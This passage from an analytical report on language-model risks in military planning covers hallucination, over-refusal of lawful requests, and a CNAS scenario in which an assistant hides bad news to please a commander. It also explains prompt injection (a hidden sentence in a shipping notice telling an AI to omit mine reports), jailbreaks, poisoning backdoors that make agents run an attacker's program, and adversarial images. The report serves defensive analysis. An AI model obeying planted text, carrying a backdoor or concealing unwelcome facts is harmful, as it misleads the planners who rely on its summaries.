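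If a fact appears only once in the training data, a model that has stored it can disclose it, and a model that has not may invent a substitute. Differential privacy therefore reduces the risk of leakage but may well increase the risk of fabrication, unless the model also learns to abstain when it lacks the fact.

The theorem covers models before fine-tuning, and developers could in principle train them to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages abstaining. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while abstaining scores zero. If graders deducted *L* points for a wrong answer, a guess with probability *p* of being right would score *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, which is positive only when *p* is greater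 than *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 3, guessing raises the expected score only above 75 per cent confidence.

Developers choose between versions of a model partly by such scores. Fine-tuning has a similar effect, because the people who rate answers often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

To measure the effect of grading, Kalai and colleagues gave four leading models from 2025 a set of 4,326 factual questions. They then added a simple safeguard in which the model answered each question twice, compared the two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. The percentages below are derived from the published scores.

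| Model | Right, no safeguard | Wrong, no safeguard | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed about two-thirds of the errors in three of the models and a third in the fourth. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who chose by accuracy alone would reject it. The tradeoff looks very different to a military analyst, because GPT-5 with the safeguard gave 30 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions and 7 fewer right ones.

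The questions were hard and asked for obscure facts, so these rates don't predict how often an assistant errs in ordinary work. But specialised vocabulary causes similar errors. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models about bacterial species with invented names and told them they could answer "NA". The models assigned properties to the imaginary species in 33.6 per cent of answers, ranging from 0.5 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 92 per cent for a small Llama model. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that models behave in much the same way on invented names and rare real ones, so invented names are a useful substitute in tests. Military reporting is full of rare names, including those of villages, minor units and local commanders.

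Whether anyone can eliminate hallucination depends on how it is defined. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match a true answer on every possible input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. These positions are compatible if the proof counts an abstention as a mismatch and OpenAI considers it acceptable, as a headquarters normally would.

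With retrieval from documents, which Yorkman and Reith call a powerful defence, the model doesn't have to recall one-off facts such as where the fuel depot was, because the prompt contains last Tuesday's report. But the documents don't answer every question, and when they don't, the pressure to guess remains. Models can also get an answer wrong when the prompt contains it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a preprint of the same research, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the word contains one D. Their mathematical analysis also covers models that search and retrieve.

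Suppose the planning cell's store contains nothing recent about a bridge on the main supply route. The morning page says "the bridge remains passable" and cites a real report. The report does describe the bridge as passable, but it is five weeks old, and the model added the word "remains". The reference makes the sentence look reliable, and the analyst will find the error only by opening the report and noticing its date. Retrieval is still a real gain if the analyst has time to do this, because nobody could trace a claim that the model invented without a source.

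The cell could also instruct the assistant to abstain when unsure. In the four-model test, models abstained more often when the penalty for errors stated in the question was higher, but they were still overconfident. With penalties of 3 and 9 points and no safeguard, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

### Departure from policy and doctrine

A model can depart from military policy by proposing actions the rules forbid or by refusing requests they allow. Both errors come from fine-tuning for the general public, because a commercial developer's examples may contain little about rules of engagement and many refusals to discuss weapons. A refusal that follows the developer's policy can therefore breach the headquarters' policy, and the model cannot determine which policy applies unless someone has trained or instructed it accordingly.

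Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR 2025*, tested whether models know the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. They used three language models to turn clauses from US documents on these subjects into multiple-choice questions, then checked the questions by hand. One question concerns an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage and the unit takes feasible precautions.

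Across 519 questions, average accuracy ranged from 81.1 per cent for Mistral 7B to 95.4 per cent for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. Questions about detainees and moral reasoning were harder than those about weapons control. Refusals were rare, but some models declined lawful questions containing phrases such as "hostile intent", apparently because these phrases set off a safety filter.

A score of 95 per cent is limited evidence that a model would apply the law correctly in practice. Each question had only three options, and in the example one wrong option was easy to rule out because it said the law never protects civilians who are killed incidentally. In practice, a model also has to recognise which rule applies without a question pointing to it. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) proposes a more realistic test, in which models choose targets in a simulated conflict and researchers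 measure the share of civilian and dual-use targets and the simulated civilian casualties.

Refusal was far more common in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026), a study by EdgeRunner AI, which builds military language models. US Army veterans wrote 221 realistic requests that a model might treat as unsafe. The study put these to 31 public models and sorted the replies into answers, refusals, deflections, admissions of ignorance and blank responses. DeepSeek R1 answered 66.7 per cent of the requests, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 46.6 per cent, GPT-5.2 4.2 per cent and GPT-5 Nano 1.5 per cent. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the highest refusal rate, at 98.2 per cent.

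These figures don't measure how often a soldier would meet a refusal in daily work, because the veterans chose requests that models were likely to refuse. The company also has a commercial interest in the result. Its scoring may understate evasive replies, since a second model judged only the replies in which software had found a phrase such as "I can't". An evasive reply without such a phrase would count as an answer. The results differ from those of Johns and colleagues because that study screened its questions to avoid violence and asked about rules, not for help with a task.

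The most useful result for a defence buyer is that fine-tuning a model on military subjects evidently doesn't teach it when to answer. Yorkman and Reith recommend fine-tuning to keep a model in line with policy, but when EdgeRunner tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on military material, the tuned model refused 96.7 per cent of the veterans' requests, compared with 97.0 per cent for the original. Another EdgeRunner model, built on a Mistral model, refused 33.8 per cent, which suggests that the choice of starting model can matter more than the tuning.

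The analyst in the planning cell might ask the assistant to summarise the past day's reporting on roadside bombs. If the assistant openly refuses, the analyst loses a few minutes reading the reports instead. A summary that left out the bombs and covered everything else would be worse, because its readers couldn't see the omission. The assistant could also break policy by revealing too much, such as by naming a source in a summary meant for wide circulation.

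Human review and automatic checks can catch rule violations that are visible in a model's output, but testing beforehand is less reliable than it looks, because a model that follows the rules once may break them the next time it is asked the same question. In the crisis scenarios of Jensen and colleagues, a model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 per cent of prompts. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

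The think tank CNAS (2026) raises the more serious possibility that a system has learned the wrong objective, not merely made mistakes. Such a system can pass its tests because the wrong objective produces the right behaviour in them. CNAS also expects a misaligned system's errors to compound, because they all tend in the same direction. For example, a planning assistant that had learned to please the commander might give accurate summaries until it had bad news to report.

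### RAND's map of AI weaknesses

The four weaknesses are kinds of bad output, and an engineer who wants to prevent them needs to know which part of the system to change. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND in July, provides a framework for this. It divides a generative AI system into components and examines each for weaknesses, from the training data and the splitting of text into tokens, through the layers of the network, to the interfaces through which people and other software use the model.

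The framework identifies 31 classes of vulnerability. It is called vulnerability-centric because it starts from the system's parts, but it also includes weaknesses that an attacker plants, such as poisoned training data.

Alhajjar and colleagues find the greatest overall risk in the training data. A flaw in that data becomes part of the model's weights, and every organisation that uses the model inherits it. They also find major exposure where outside text reaches the model: the context window (the text a model can process at once), the retrieval software, and the boundary between instructions and other material in the prompt.

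For the planning cell, these two areas call for different kinds of control. The headquarters can inspect its document store, delete a bad passage and see the effect the next morning. It probably can't inspect a commercial model's training data, so it has to rely on the developer's records and its own tests.

The most important finding for maintenance is that patches can only partly fix many of these vulnerabilities. Weaknesses that come from statistical learning are harder to patch than coding errors. If the planning cell's retrieval software fails to check whether a user may read a file, for example, a programmer can find where the check is missing, add it and test the software. If the corrected version passes the test once, it will pass again, and users can install it.

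Suppose the model invents the name of a village. This behaviour depends on billions of weights that the model also uses for every other task. There is no faulty line of code to correct, because the training ran as designed. Further training on examples of admitting ignorance usually helps, but engineers can't be sure that it will work when a question is phrased differently, or that it has left other behaviour unchanged.

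Testing is also harder because a model usually picks its tokens partly at random. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 attempts has a 37 per cent chance of never appearing in 1,000 tests. An organisation would need about 3,000 tests without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000, and that result would hold only for the kinds of prompt it had tried. Alhajjar and colleagues therefore recommend large-scale tests that allow for chance.

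Instead of a patch, they recommend safeguards in the system's design, limits on its use, checks on where data came from, and continuous monitoring. They acknowledge that these measures may reduce a weakness without removing it. The contrast with ordinary software isn't absolute, since conventional systems also have design flaws that persist across versions, and AI systems still contain plenty of ordinary code. The missing permission check can be fully patched, so attributing every leak to the nature of AI would not excuse a headquarters for leaving it unfixed.

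### Pispa and Halunen's taxonomy

An earlier scheme from a defence university classifies each vulnerability in three ways at once. At the 2024 edition of the conference where Yorkman and Reith later presented their paper, Pispa and Halunen, in *A Comprehensive Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Taxonomy*, proposed that an assessor should record:

- the phase in which the vulnerability arises: development, training or deployment
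- the qualities it undermines: accuracy, fairness, privacy, reliability, resiliency, robustness or safety
- its effect, on a seven-step scale that runs from a system that works correctly to one that takes actions outside its normal limits under an attacker's direction

The first part resembles RAND's division by component but is much coarser. The second part can include all four of Yorkman and Reith's weaknesses, because bias affects fairness, leakage affects privacy, and a single flaw can undermine several qualities. Pispa and Halunen applied the scheme to two published attacks, one using tampered hardware and the other altered road signs. They number the scale from one in some places and from zero in others, so two assessors could easily record different levels for the same flaw.

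The scale measures how far the system departs from its intended behaviour and how much control an attacker gains. Pispa and Halunen warn that this isn't the same as severity. In their example, disabling a car's collision avoidance ranks below taking over its entertainment system, although the first could kill someone. The scale is also poorly suited to harm that occurs without an attacker. For example, a model that disclosed a source's name while otherwise working normally would rank near the bottom.

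## Threat-centric risks: deliberate attacks by adversaries

Weaknesses in a language model can cause harm without any enemy, but an enemy can also look for them, create new ones or time an attack for when they matter most. Yorkman and Reith describe two kinds of deliberate attack, prompt manipulation and data poisoning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy written for NIST, lists many more. It covers only deliberate attacks, not ordinary inaccuracy, so it is a good check on the threat-centric category.

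### Goal, knowledge and access

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks partly by the attacker's goal. An availability attack stops users from getting answers when they need them. An integrity attack makes the system produce answers that suit the attacker, and a privacy attack extracts restricted information about the data or the model. Attackers of generative models may also want to bypass the owner's restrictions, for example to get help with a forbidden task.

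Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the model's weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows almost nothing and can at most send requests and see the answers. Grey-box attacks lie in between. Researchers use white-box attacks to test a system against the worst case, but black-box attacks are usually more realistic. Secrecy protects a military system less if it runs a commercial model, because an adversary can practise on the same model.

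The attacker's access matters most to a defender, because an organisation can often restrict it. Some kinds of access let an attacker plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular word or pattern triggers. The last column of the table applies the taxonomy to the planning cell's assistant.

| Access | What the attacker can do | Attacks it allows | Who might have it in the planning cell's case |
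|---|---|---|---|
| Query access | Type requests and read the answers | Direct prompt injection, extraction of secrets, copying of the model's behaviour | A disloyal officer, or an intruder with a stolen password |
| Resource control | Change a document that the model will read | Indirect prompt injection | Anyone who can publish a shipping notice that the software copies |
| Training data control | Add or change training text | Data poisoning, including backdoors | Anyone whose web page the commercial developer collects |
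| Model control | Change the weights | Backdoors, removal of safeguards | An employee of the supplier, or someone who handles the model on its way to the headquarters |

The taxonomy describes what attackers could do but gives no probabilities. Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave open how an organisation should weigh these attacks when deciding whether to use a system.

### Prompt injection

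Prompt injection works because a language model's prompt mixes instructions with data. Vassilev and colleagues compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a website's database runs commands that a visitor typed into a form. Programmers can fix SQL injection by sending the commands and the visitor's text separately, but a language model receives instructions and data together.

In a direct attack, the attacker is the user. The best-known form is the jailbreak, a request worded to get past a model's refusals. Jailbreaks work partly because developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can look for wording that brings these aims into conflict. Refusal training also covers fewer situations than general training, so a model may be able to follow a request in a rare language that its refusal training did not include. Attackers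 can automate the search by using one model to generate attempts and another to evaluate the target's answers.

Direct attacks can also extract information. In one experiment that Vassilev and colleagues cite, a small set of fixed questions extracted more than 60 per cent of the hidden standing instructions for certain combinations of model and data. In other work, some models disclosed email addresses at rates above 8 per cent, although they sometimes attributed an address to the wrong person. These models are now old, and success rates change with every new model and attack, so a headquarters would have to measure the rate for its own assistant.

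On a classified network, a direct attacker needs an account. How much damage the attacker could do depends on where the organisation put its controls. If the retrieval software checks the user's permissions before it retrieves a file, clever wording can't extract a file the attacker isn't permitted to see, because the model never receives it. If the only protection is an instruction telling the model not to reveal personnel records, a jailbreak could expose all of them.

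Yorkman and Reith define prompt manipulation as an adversary crafting malicious prompts, and they don't discuss attacks through documents that a model reads, which Vassilev and colleagues call indirect prompt injection. This omission matters in defence because an attacker who uses a document doesn't need an account on the system. Researchers have used indirect prompt injection to make models summarise a source wrongly, hide a source, or repeat a statement the attacker chose. They have also made models run long, pointless tasks before answering, and send a user's private data to an outside address.

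The planning cell's assistant can't send messages, so an outsider would find it hard to steal data this way. The outsider could still try to alter the morning page. Suppose a foreign intelligence service publishes a shipping notice with an extra sentence, invisible to a human reader, that tells any AI system to leave out reports of mines. The attack succeeds only if every one of these steps does:

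1. The software copies the notice onto the classified network, with the hidden sentence intact.
2. The retrieval software selects the passage that contains the sentence.
3. The model follows the sentence instead of its standing instructions.
4. The analyst doesn't notice that the mines are missing.

The attacker controls only the wording and never sees the result. If each step independently had an even chance of success, a single notice would work about 6 per cent of the time. But publishing costs little, so a patient attacker could publish hundreds. The analyst's request is also the same every morning, so the attacker can guess roughly what the retrieval software will search for.

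A planted document can change a model's answer without containing a command. In an attack called PoisonedRAG, researchers added documents with false content to a model's document store. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that five documents per question were enough to produce the attacker's chosen answer more than 90 per cent of the time. The attacker had to know the question in advance, so the figure does not apply to arbitrary requests. Vassilev and colleagues describe a later attack, Phantom, that needs only one planted document.

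The survey by Vassilev and colleagues classifies PoisonedRAG as indirect prompt injection, while the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* classifies it as data poisoning. The distinction matters in practice because a filter that searches for hidden commands will miss a false statement written in ordinary prose.

Developers can mark off untrusted text, train the model to give it less authority, and use a second model to screen inputs and outputs. None of these defences gives full protection. The screening model is also a language model, so the same attack may work on both. Yorkman and Reith acknowledge that keyword filters miss sophisticated attacks.

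Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers assume some injections will succeed and limit what a successful one can do. One way they suggest is to let a model deal with untrusted sources only through a well-defined interface. In the planning cell, a separate model with no access to classified reports could turn each shipping notice into a short record of ship, port and date, and the main assistant would see only that record. Software could keep out a hidden command by rejecting anything in the date field that wasn't a date, but a false date would still get through.

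### Data poisoning and backdoors

To poison a model's training, an attacker must place text where the developer will collect it. The attacker may want to make the model worse in general or to plant a backdoor that activates when the input contains a trigger. Backdoors are harder to find because the model behaves normally in every test that lacks the trigger.

Researchers long assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally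 more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. They also varied the amount of clean data and repeated each setting three times, training 72 models in total.

Each poisoned document began with an ordinary passage, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish whenever it saw the trigger, so they compared the perplexity of its output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average penalty −log *p* per token, so a perplexity of 50 means each token was as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely options. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

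The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents were 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. In further experiments, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the training data. One backdoor made a model switch from English to German. Another, planted during fine-tuning, made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise have refused.

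Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the extra clean text. The attacker probably also benefits because clean text almost never contains the trigger, and so does little to correct what the model has learned about the trigger.

The experiment has two important limits. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour that a user would notice at once, and the researchers didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. When they continued training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened.

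A follow-up in October 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, addressed both limits. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 per cent of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to train each model as an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server.

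The researchers compared two triggers. The rare trigger was an odd string of characters that the attacker must place in something the agent reads. The ordinary trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name, which would appear naturally on that company's computers. The table shows the share of test requests for which the finished agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts. The results are for the more effective of two styles of poisoned document.

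| Size of model (weights) | Ordinary trigger | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The success rate for a single attempt is lower than the rates in the table. An average rate as low as 8 per cent per attempt could produce the 92.7 per cent result, which counts at least one success in 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues argue that 32 attempts is a fair measure because an agent in daily use encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

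The more effective poisoned documents stated in ordinary prose, for example in a programmer's note about a routine repair, that the trigger called for the command. Poisoned documents that demonstrated the behaviour in sample conversations with an agent reached only 3.2 per cent with the ordinary trigger in the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training overwrote the habit the model learned from the conversations but did not correct the supposed fact it learned from the prose. The prose is also harder for defenders to filter out.

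Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors in predictive systems, such as image classifiers, as the only attacks that require control over both the training data and the later inputs. With an ordinary trigger, the attacker does not need to control the later inputs, because the victim supplies them. In a military system, the name of a port or a weapon might be such a trigger, although Hu and colleagues tested only file locations.

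The two studies together do not show that 250 documents can hijack an agent. According to Hu and colleagues, 0.0005 per cent of their training data is 2,500 documents, so the 0.1 per cent used for the results in the table is about 500,000. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the largest model issued the command for 1.4 per cent of requests, in a single training run. Hu and colleagues did not test the ordinary trigger at such low levels. Training a model to produce a more complex behaviour that survives further training evidently takes more poisoned documents than training it to produce gibberish, but nobody can yet say how many more for a model of the size that armed forces use.

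General damage to a model follows a different rule from a backdoor, because it depends on the share of the data that is bad. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether some of the data was corrupted. They found that the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, Δ, roughly follows

Δ ≈ *C* × *ε*^*a*

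where *ε* is the corrupted share, and *C* and *a* depend on the model and the length of training. If the model's parameters shifted smoothly as the share grew, *a* would normally be 2, and cutting the share to a tenth would cut the damage to a hundredth. The measured exponent was not a whole number.

To explain this, Halder and colleagues analysed a simplified model in which rare examples carry much of the information. Ignoring extreme values loses some of that information, but keeping them lets in more of the poison. Even the best compromise can give an exponent well below 2. With an exponent of 0.6, which their formula allows in one case, cutting the corrupted share to a tenth would cut the damage only to a quarter. Small amounts of bad data may therefore do more harm than the smooth calculation predicts. A saboteur who wants to cause general damage still needs much more text than one who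 wants a backdoor, and general damage shows up in ordinary tests.

Getting poisoned text into a training set is at least partly feasible. Some image datasets are lists of web links, and an attacker can buy expired web addresses on the list and change their content. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* puts the cost of poisoning 0.01 per cent of one dataset of 400 million images this way at about $60. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, show that attackers could also post on public discussion pages on other people's websites. They developed a method for estimating how much of this material survives when developers collect and clean their data. Hu and colleagues instead assumed that the poisoned documents had already reached the training set.

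The documented cases of poisoning outside the laboratory are older and simpler. In 2016, Twitter users took less than 24 hours to teach Microsoft's chatbot Tay to write offensive messages. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Someone also submitted altered samples of a ransomware family to the VirusTotal security service, which then misclassified that family. Vassilev and colleagues note that all three systems were learning continuously from new data. Attackers could therefore try something, see the effect and try again. They can't do this with a language model that is trained once and then released.

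Developers can prefer trusted sources, screen documents for suspicious content, and check downloaded files against digital fingerprints from the dataset's publisher. Fingerprints stop the attack through expired web addresses, but they do not detect poison already in the files when the publisher fingerprinted them. Screening has to be almost perfect if a few hundred documents are enough to poison a model. The isolated training environment that Yorkman and Reith recommend protects a model that a defence organisation trains itself, but it does not protect against poison already in a commercial one.

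Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they take effect. Software can block commands that aren't on an approved list, or ask a person to confirm risky ones. These checks work whatever the trigger was. They don't help the planning cell, whose assistant only writes text, because no list of approved sentences could separate a true summary from a false one.

### Adversarial inputs to sensors

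Yorkman and Reith use "adversarial input" for text prompts, but most research on adversarial inputs concerns images. An attacker alters an image, or the object in front of the camera, so that recognition software misclassifies it while a person still recognises it.

Tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a recogniser's output. Suppose a simple recogniser multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds the results, and labels the image "truck" if the total is above zero. If every pixel changes by one step of brightness, up or down at random, the changes mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 1. If an attacker instead changes every pixel by one step in the direction that lowers the total, the total falls by 100. A person would see no difference between the two altered images.

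Neural networks are more complicated, but an attacker who has the weights can calculate which direction is harmful for each pixel. One standard method changes an image *x* to

*x*′ = *x* + *ε* × sign(∇ₓ*L*)

where *L* is the model's error on the correct label, ∇ₓ*L* shows how that error responds to each pixel, and *ε* is the size of the step. An attacker without the weights can send the system trial images, and recent methods usually need fewer than 1,000. Another option is to build a substitute model and attack that, because a pattern that fools one model often fools others.

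An enemy who wants to hide a truck from a drone has to put a pattern that fools the recognition software on the truck itself, because they can't edit the drone's video. The pattern has to work at different distances, at different angles and in different light, so attackers calculate one that works on average over many simulated views. Researchers have fooled face recognition with printed spectacle frames and road-sign recognition with black and white stickers. Software that finds objects within a larger scene, as military systems must, is harder to fool than software that labels a single object, because the pattern has to defeat many overlapping estimates of where the object is.

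Two cases in the survey by Vassilev and colleagues suggest that criminals who deceive image recognition generally use the simplest method that works. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me detected more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks, many connected with fraudulent claims for unemployment benefit. People used masks, deepfakes, and pictures or videos of others. In the other case, researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial detector of fraudulent sites had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, whose creators had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of calculating a pattern.

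Defences have a poor record. Researchers have broken 10 methods for detecting adversarial images in one study and 13 proposed defences in another, usually by designing an attack for each one. Vassilev and colleagues consider three approaches promising, including adversarial training and formal verification. Adversarial training teaches a model with altered images that have the correct labels, but it usually reduces accuracy somewhat on normal images. Formal verification proves mathematically that a model's output meets a requirement, but it is hard to apply to large models.

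The remaining approach, randomised smoothing, gives a guarantee that is easy to calculate. The software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation *σ* and the model gives that answer with probability *p*, no alteration smaller than

*R* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can change the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, *R* is about 1.2. A painted pattern that changes 1,000 pixels by 0.5 each has a size of about 16, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. Smoothing protects against faint changes spread over an image, and an enemy with a paintbrush is under no obligation to be faint.

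Adding a second sensor, such as a thermal camera, may not protect a model from attack. Vassilev and colleagues warn that combining different kinds of data doesn't necessarily make a model more robust, because an attack on one kind can be enough to fool it unless developers train it to resist such attacks. They also report attacks on several kinds of data at once. A second sensor still makes the enemy's task harder if separate software interprets its data and a person compares the results.

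### Model theft and compromised suppliers

Yorkman and Reith have no separate heading for model theft. An adversary can steal a model by copying its weights through ordinary espionage or by learning from its answers, a method Vassilev and colleagues call model extraction. Extraction does not produce an exact copy, but an attacker can train a substitute that behaves similarly, and researchers have recovered parts of the internal structure of commercial language models through queries alone. In war, an enemy may also recover the hardware. A drone that recognises vehicles by itself carries its model on board, so a crashed one could give the enemy the weights unless the designers had protected them. The loss goes beyond the cost of development because the thief can prepare and test white-box attacks in private before using them. If the headquarters had fine-tuned the stolen model on secret reports,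 the thief could also search it for memorised passages. Limits on the number of queries slow extraction, but a well-resourced attacker can get round them.

Yorkman and Reith also have no heading for compromised suppliers, although they do recommend checks on model updates. Few armed forces train a large model from scratch. They take a model from a company or a public collection, along with software libraries and datasets from others, and anyone in that chain could insert a backdoor directly into the weights without having to get past a developer's data screening. The backdoor can survive the customer's fine-tuning or further safety training. It is also hard to find by inspection, because programmers can't read billions of weights the way they read source code. In theory, an attacker could build a backdoor that no test could detect, though the method's practicality is unproven. Vassilev and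 colleagues also describe models that behave well at full precision but harmfully after compression, which engineers use to fit a model onto a small device. A headquarters that tested only the full model could therefore miss harmful behaviour in the compressed version it installed. It can reduce the danger by recording where each component came from, testing the version it will actually use, and treating the model's output as untrusted.

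### From the laboratory to the field

Laboratory attacks show that a weakness exists, but researchers usually give the attacker knowledge and access that a real enemy might not have. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, RAND, 2022) examined this problem for image recognition. It concluded that attacks designed to hide objects posed less risk to US defence systems than the academic literature implied, and that many were infeasible in operations. The attacker needed too much knowledge of the target model and often had no practical way to deliver the altered input. Cheaper methods that didn't involve AI usually worked better, such as parking a truck under trees, which also hides it from human observers.

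That judgement was about hiding objects from cameras, and two of its three reasons are weaker for a language model that reads open sources. First, the attacker needs little knowledge of the model. Hu and colleagues' poisoned documents worked even though they were written without knowledge of the later training or the format of the agent's prompts. Second, delivery is easier, because the planning cell's own software fetches the attacker's text from the internet and carries it onto the classified network.

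An adversary who wants to mislead planners can simply publish a plausible lie, which requires no hidden commands or triggers and may deceive both the model and the analyst. The Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material, is the best-known possible case of someone trying this against language models on a large scale.

The network has about 150 sites and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Researchers who studied the network coined the term "LLM grooming" for flooding the web with text meant for models instead of people. Their article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, describes this only as the network's potential intent. In March 2025,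 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33 per cent of answers.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate. In April 2025 they repeatedly put 13 questions based on the network's claims to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 from two countries, collecting 416 answers. Only 5 per cent supported a false claim, and 8 per cent cited a site in the network. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for choosing obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for including in its count answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

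All 34 answers that cited the network were replies to narrow questions about details that mainstream media had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame "data voids", subjects on which reliable information is scarce, rather than successful grooming. The evidence supports them on how often the network is cited but is less decisive about the cause. A propagandist who publishes millions of articles will fill many voids, and may have intended to, so the two explanations are compatible. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone can create a void artificially.

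It is also unclear whether the network has affected any model's weights. The Alliance for Securing Democracy writes that the network's articles enter the training data of major chatbots, but NewsGuard's statement, quoted in Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), refers to the data that chatbots retrieve. Almost all the citations in the later test came from one chatbot, Copilot, which suggests that its search software found the articles in response to the question. Retrieval is the more urgent concern for the planning cell because a false article can reach the morning page within hours.

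An average of 5 per cent is not very reassuring for military users, who often ask about villages and minor units that mainstream media don't cover. In the test by Alyukov and colleagues, about one in ten answers to the ten narrow questions cited the network. Of the answers that cited the network without endorsing the claim, about a third presented the matter as one of "conflicting reports". That might satisfy a propagandist, since a planner who believes the facts are in dispute may wait for better information.

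The network's method could also make a false report look well supported, because its sites copy the same material under different names. Retrieval software might return five passages from five websites that all go back to one press release. The labels on the planning cell's documents record where the software found each one but not who first wrote it, so an analyst counting the references on the morning page would take the press release for five separate sources.

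## Risks that fit both categories or neither

Many attacks on language models depend on a weakness in the model, and attackers plant some of these weaknesses themselves. To place a risk in Yorkman and Reith's framework, it helps to ask whether the harm would remain if there were no adversary, and whether it would remain if the weakness were removed.

An adversary here is a person or organisation that deliberately acts against the system or its users. A weakness is a flaw in the AI system itself, including the software and documents around the model. If flaws outside the system counted, the test would be useless, because almost any harm depends on some weakness somewhere, such as a roof that can't stop a missile.

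| Would the harm remain with no adversary? | Would it remain with the weakness removed? | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Vulnerability-centric only | The model invents the name of a village |
| No | Yes | Threat-centric only | A missile destroys the data centre that runs the model |
| No | No | Both | A hidden sentence in a shipping notice makes the model leave out reports of mines |
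| Yes | Yes | Neither | The supplier withdraws the model |

Yorkman and Reith list two attacks as threat-centric, prompt manipulation and data poisoning. Both belong in the row for risks that need an adversary and a weakness. Their paper has almost nothing for the row for risks that need only an adversary. The closest example is someone using a language model to write false intelligence reports or propaganda, which an enemy could do with its own model. In practice, the framework separates weaknesses that cause harm on their own from weaknesses that somebody exploits. This distinction is useful, but it differs from the one in their definitions, which contrast internal weaknesses with external threats.

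The test can mislead when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. Suppose a forged notice and a hallucination independently put the same false sentence on the planning cell's morning page. The sentence would still appear if either one were removed, so both answers are yes, even though both categories apply. An assessor can catch such cases by asking whether the sentence would still appear if both causes were removed.

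### Attacks that depend on a weakness

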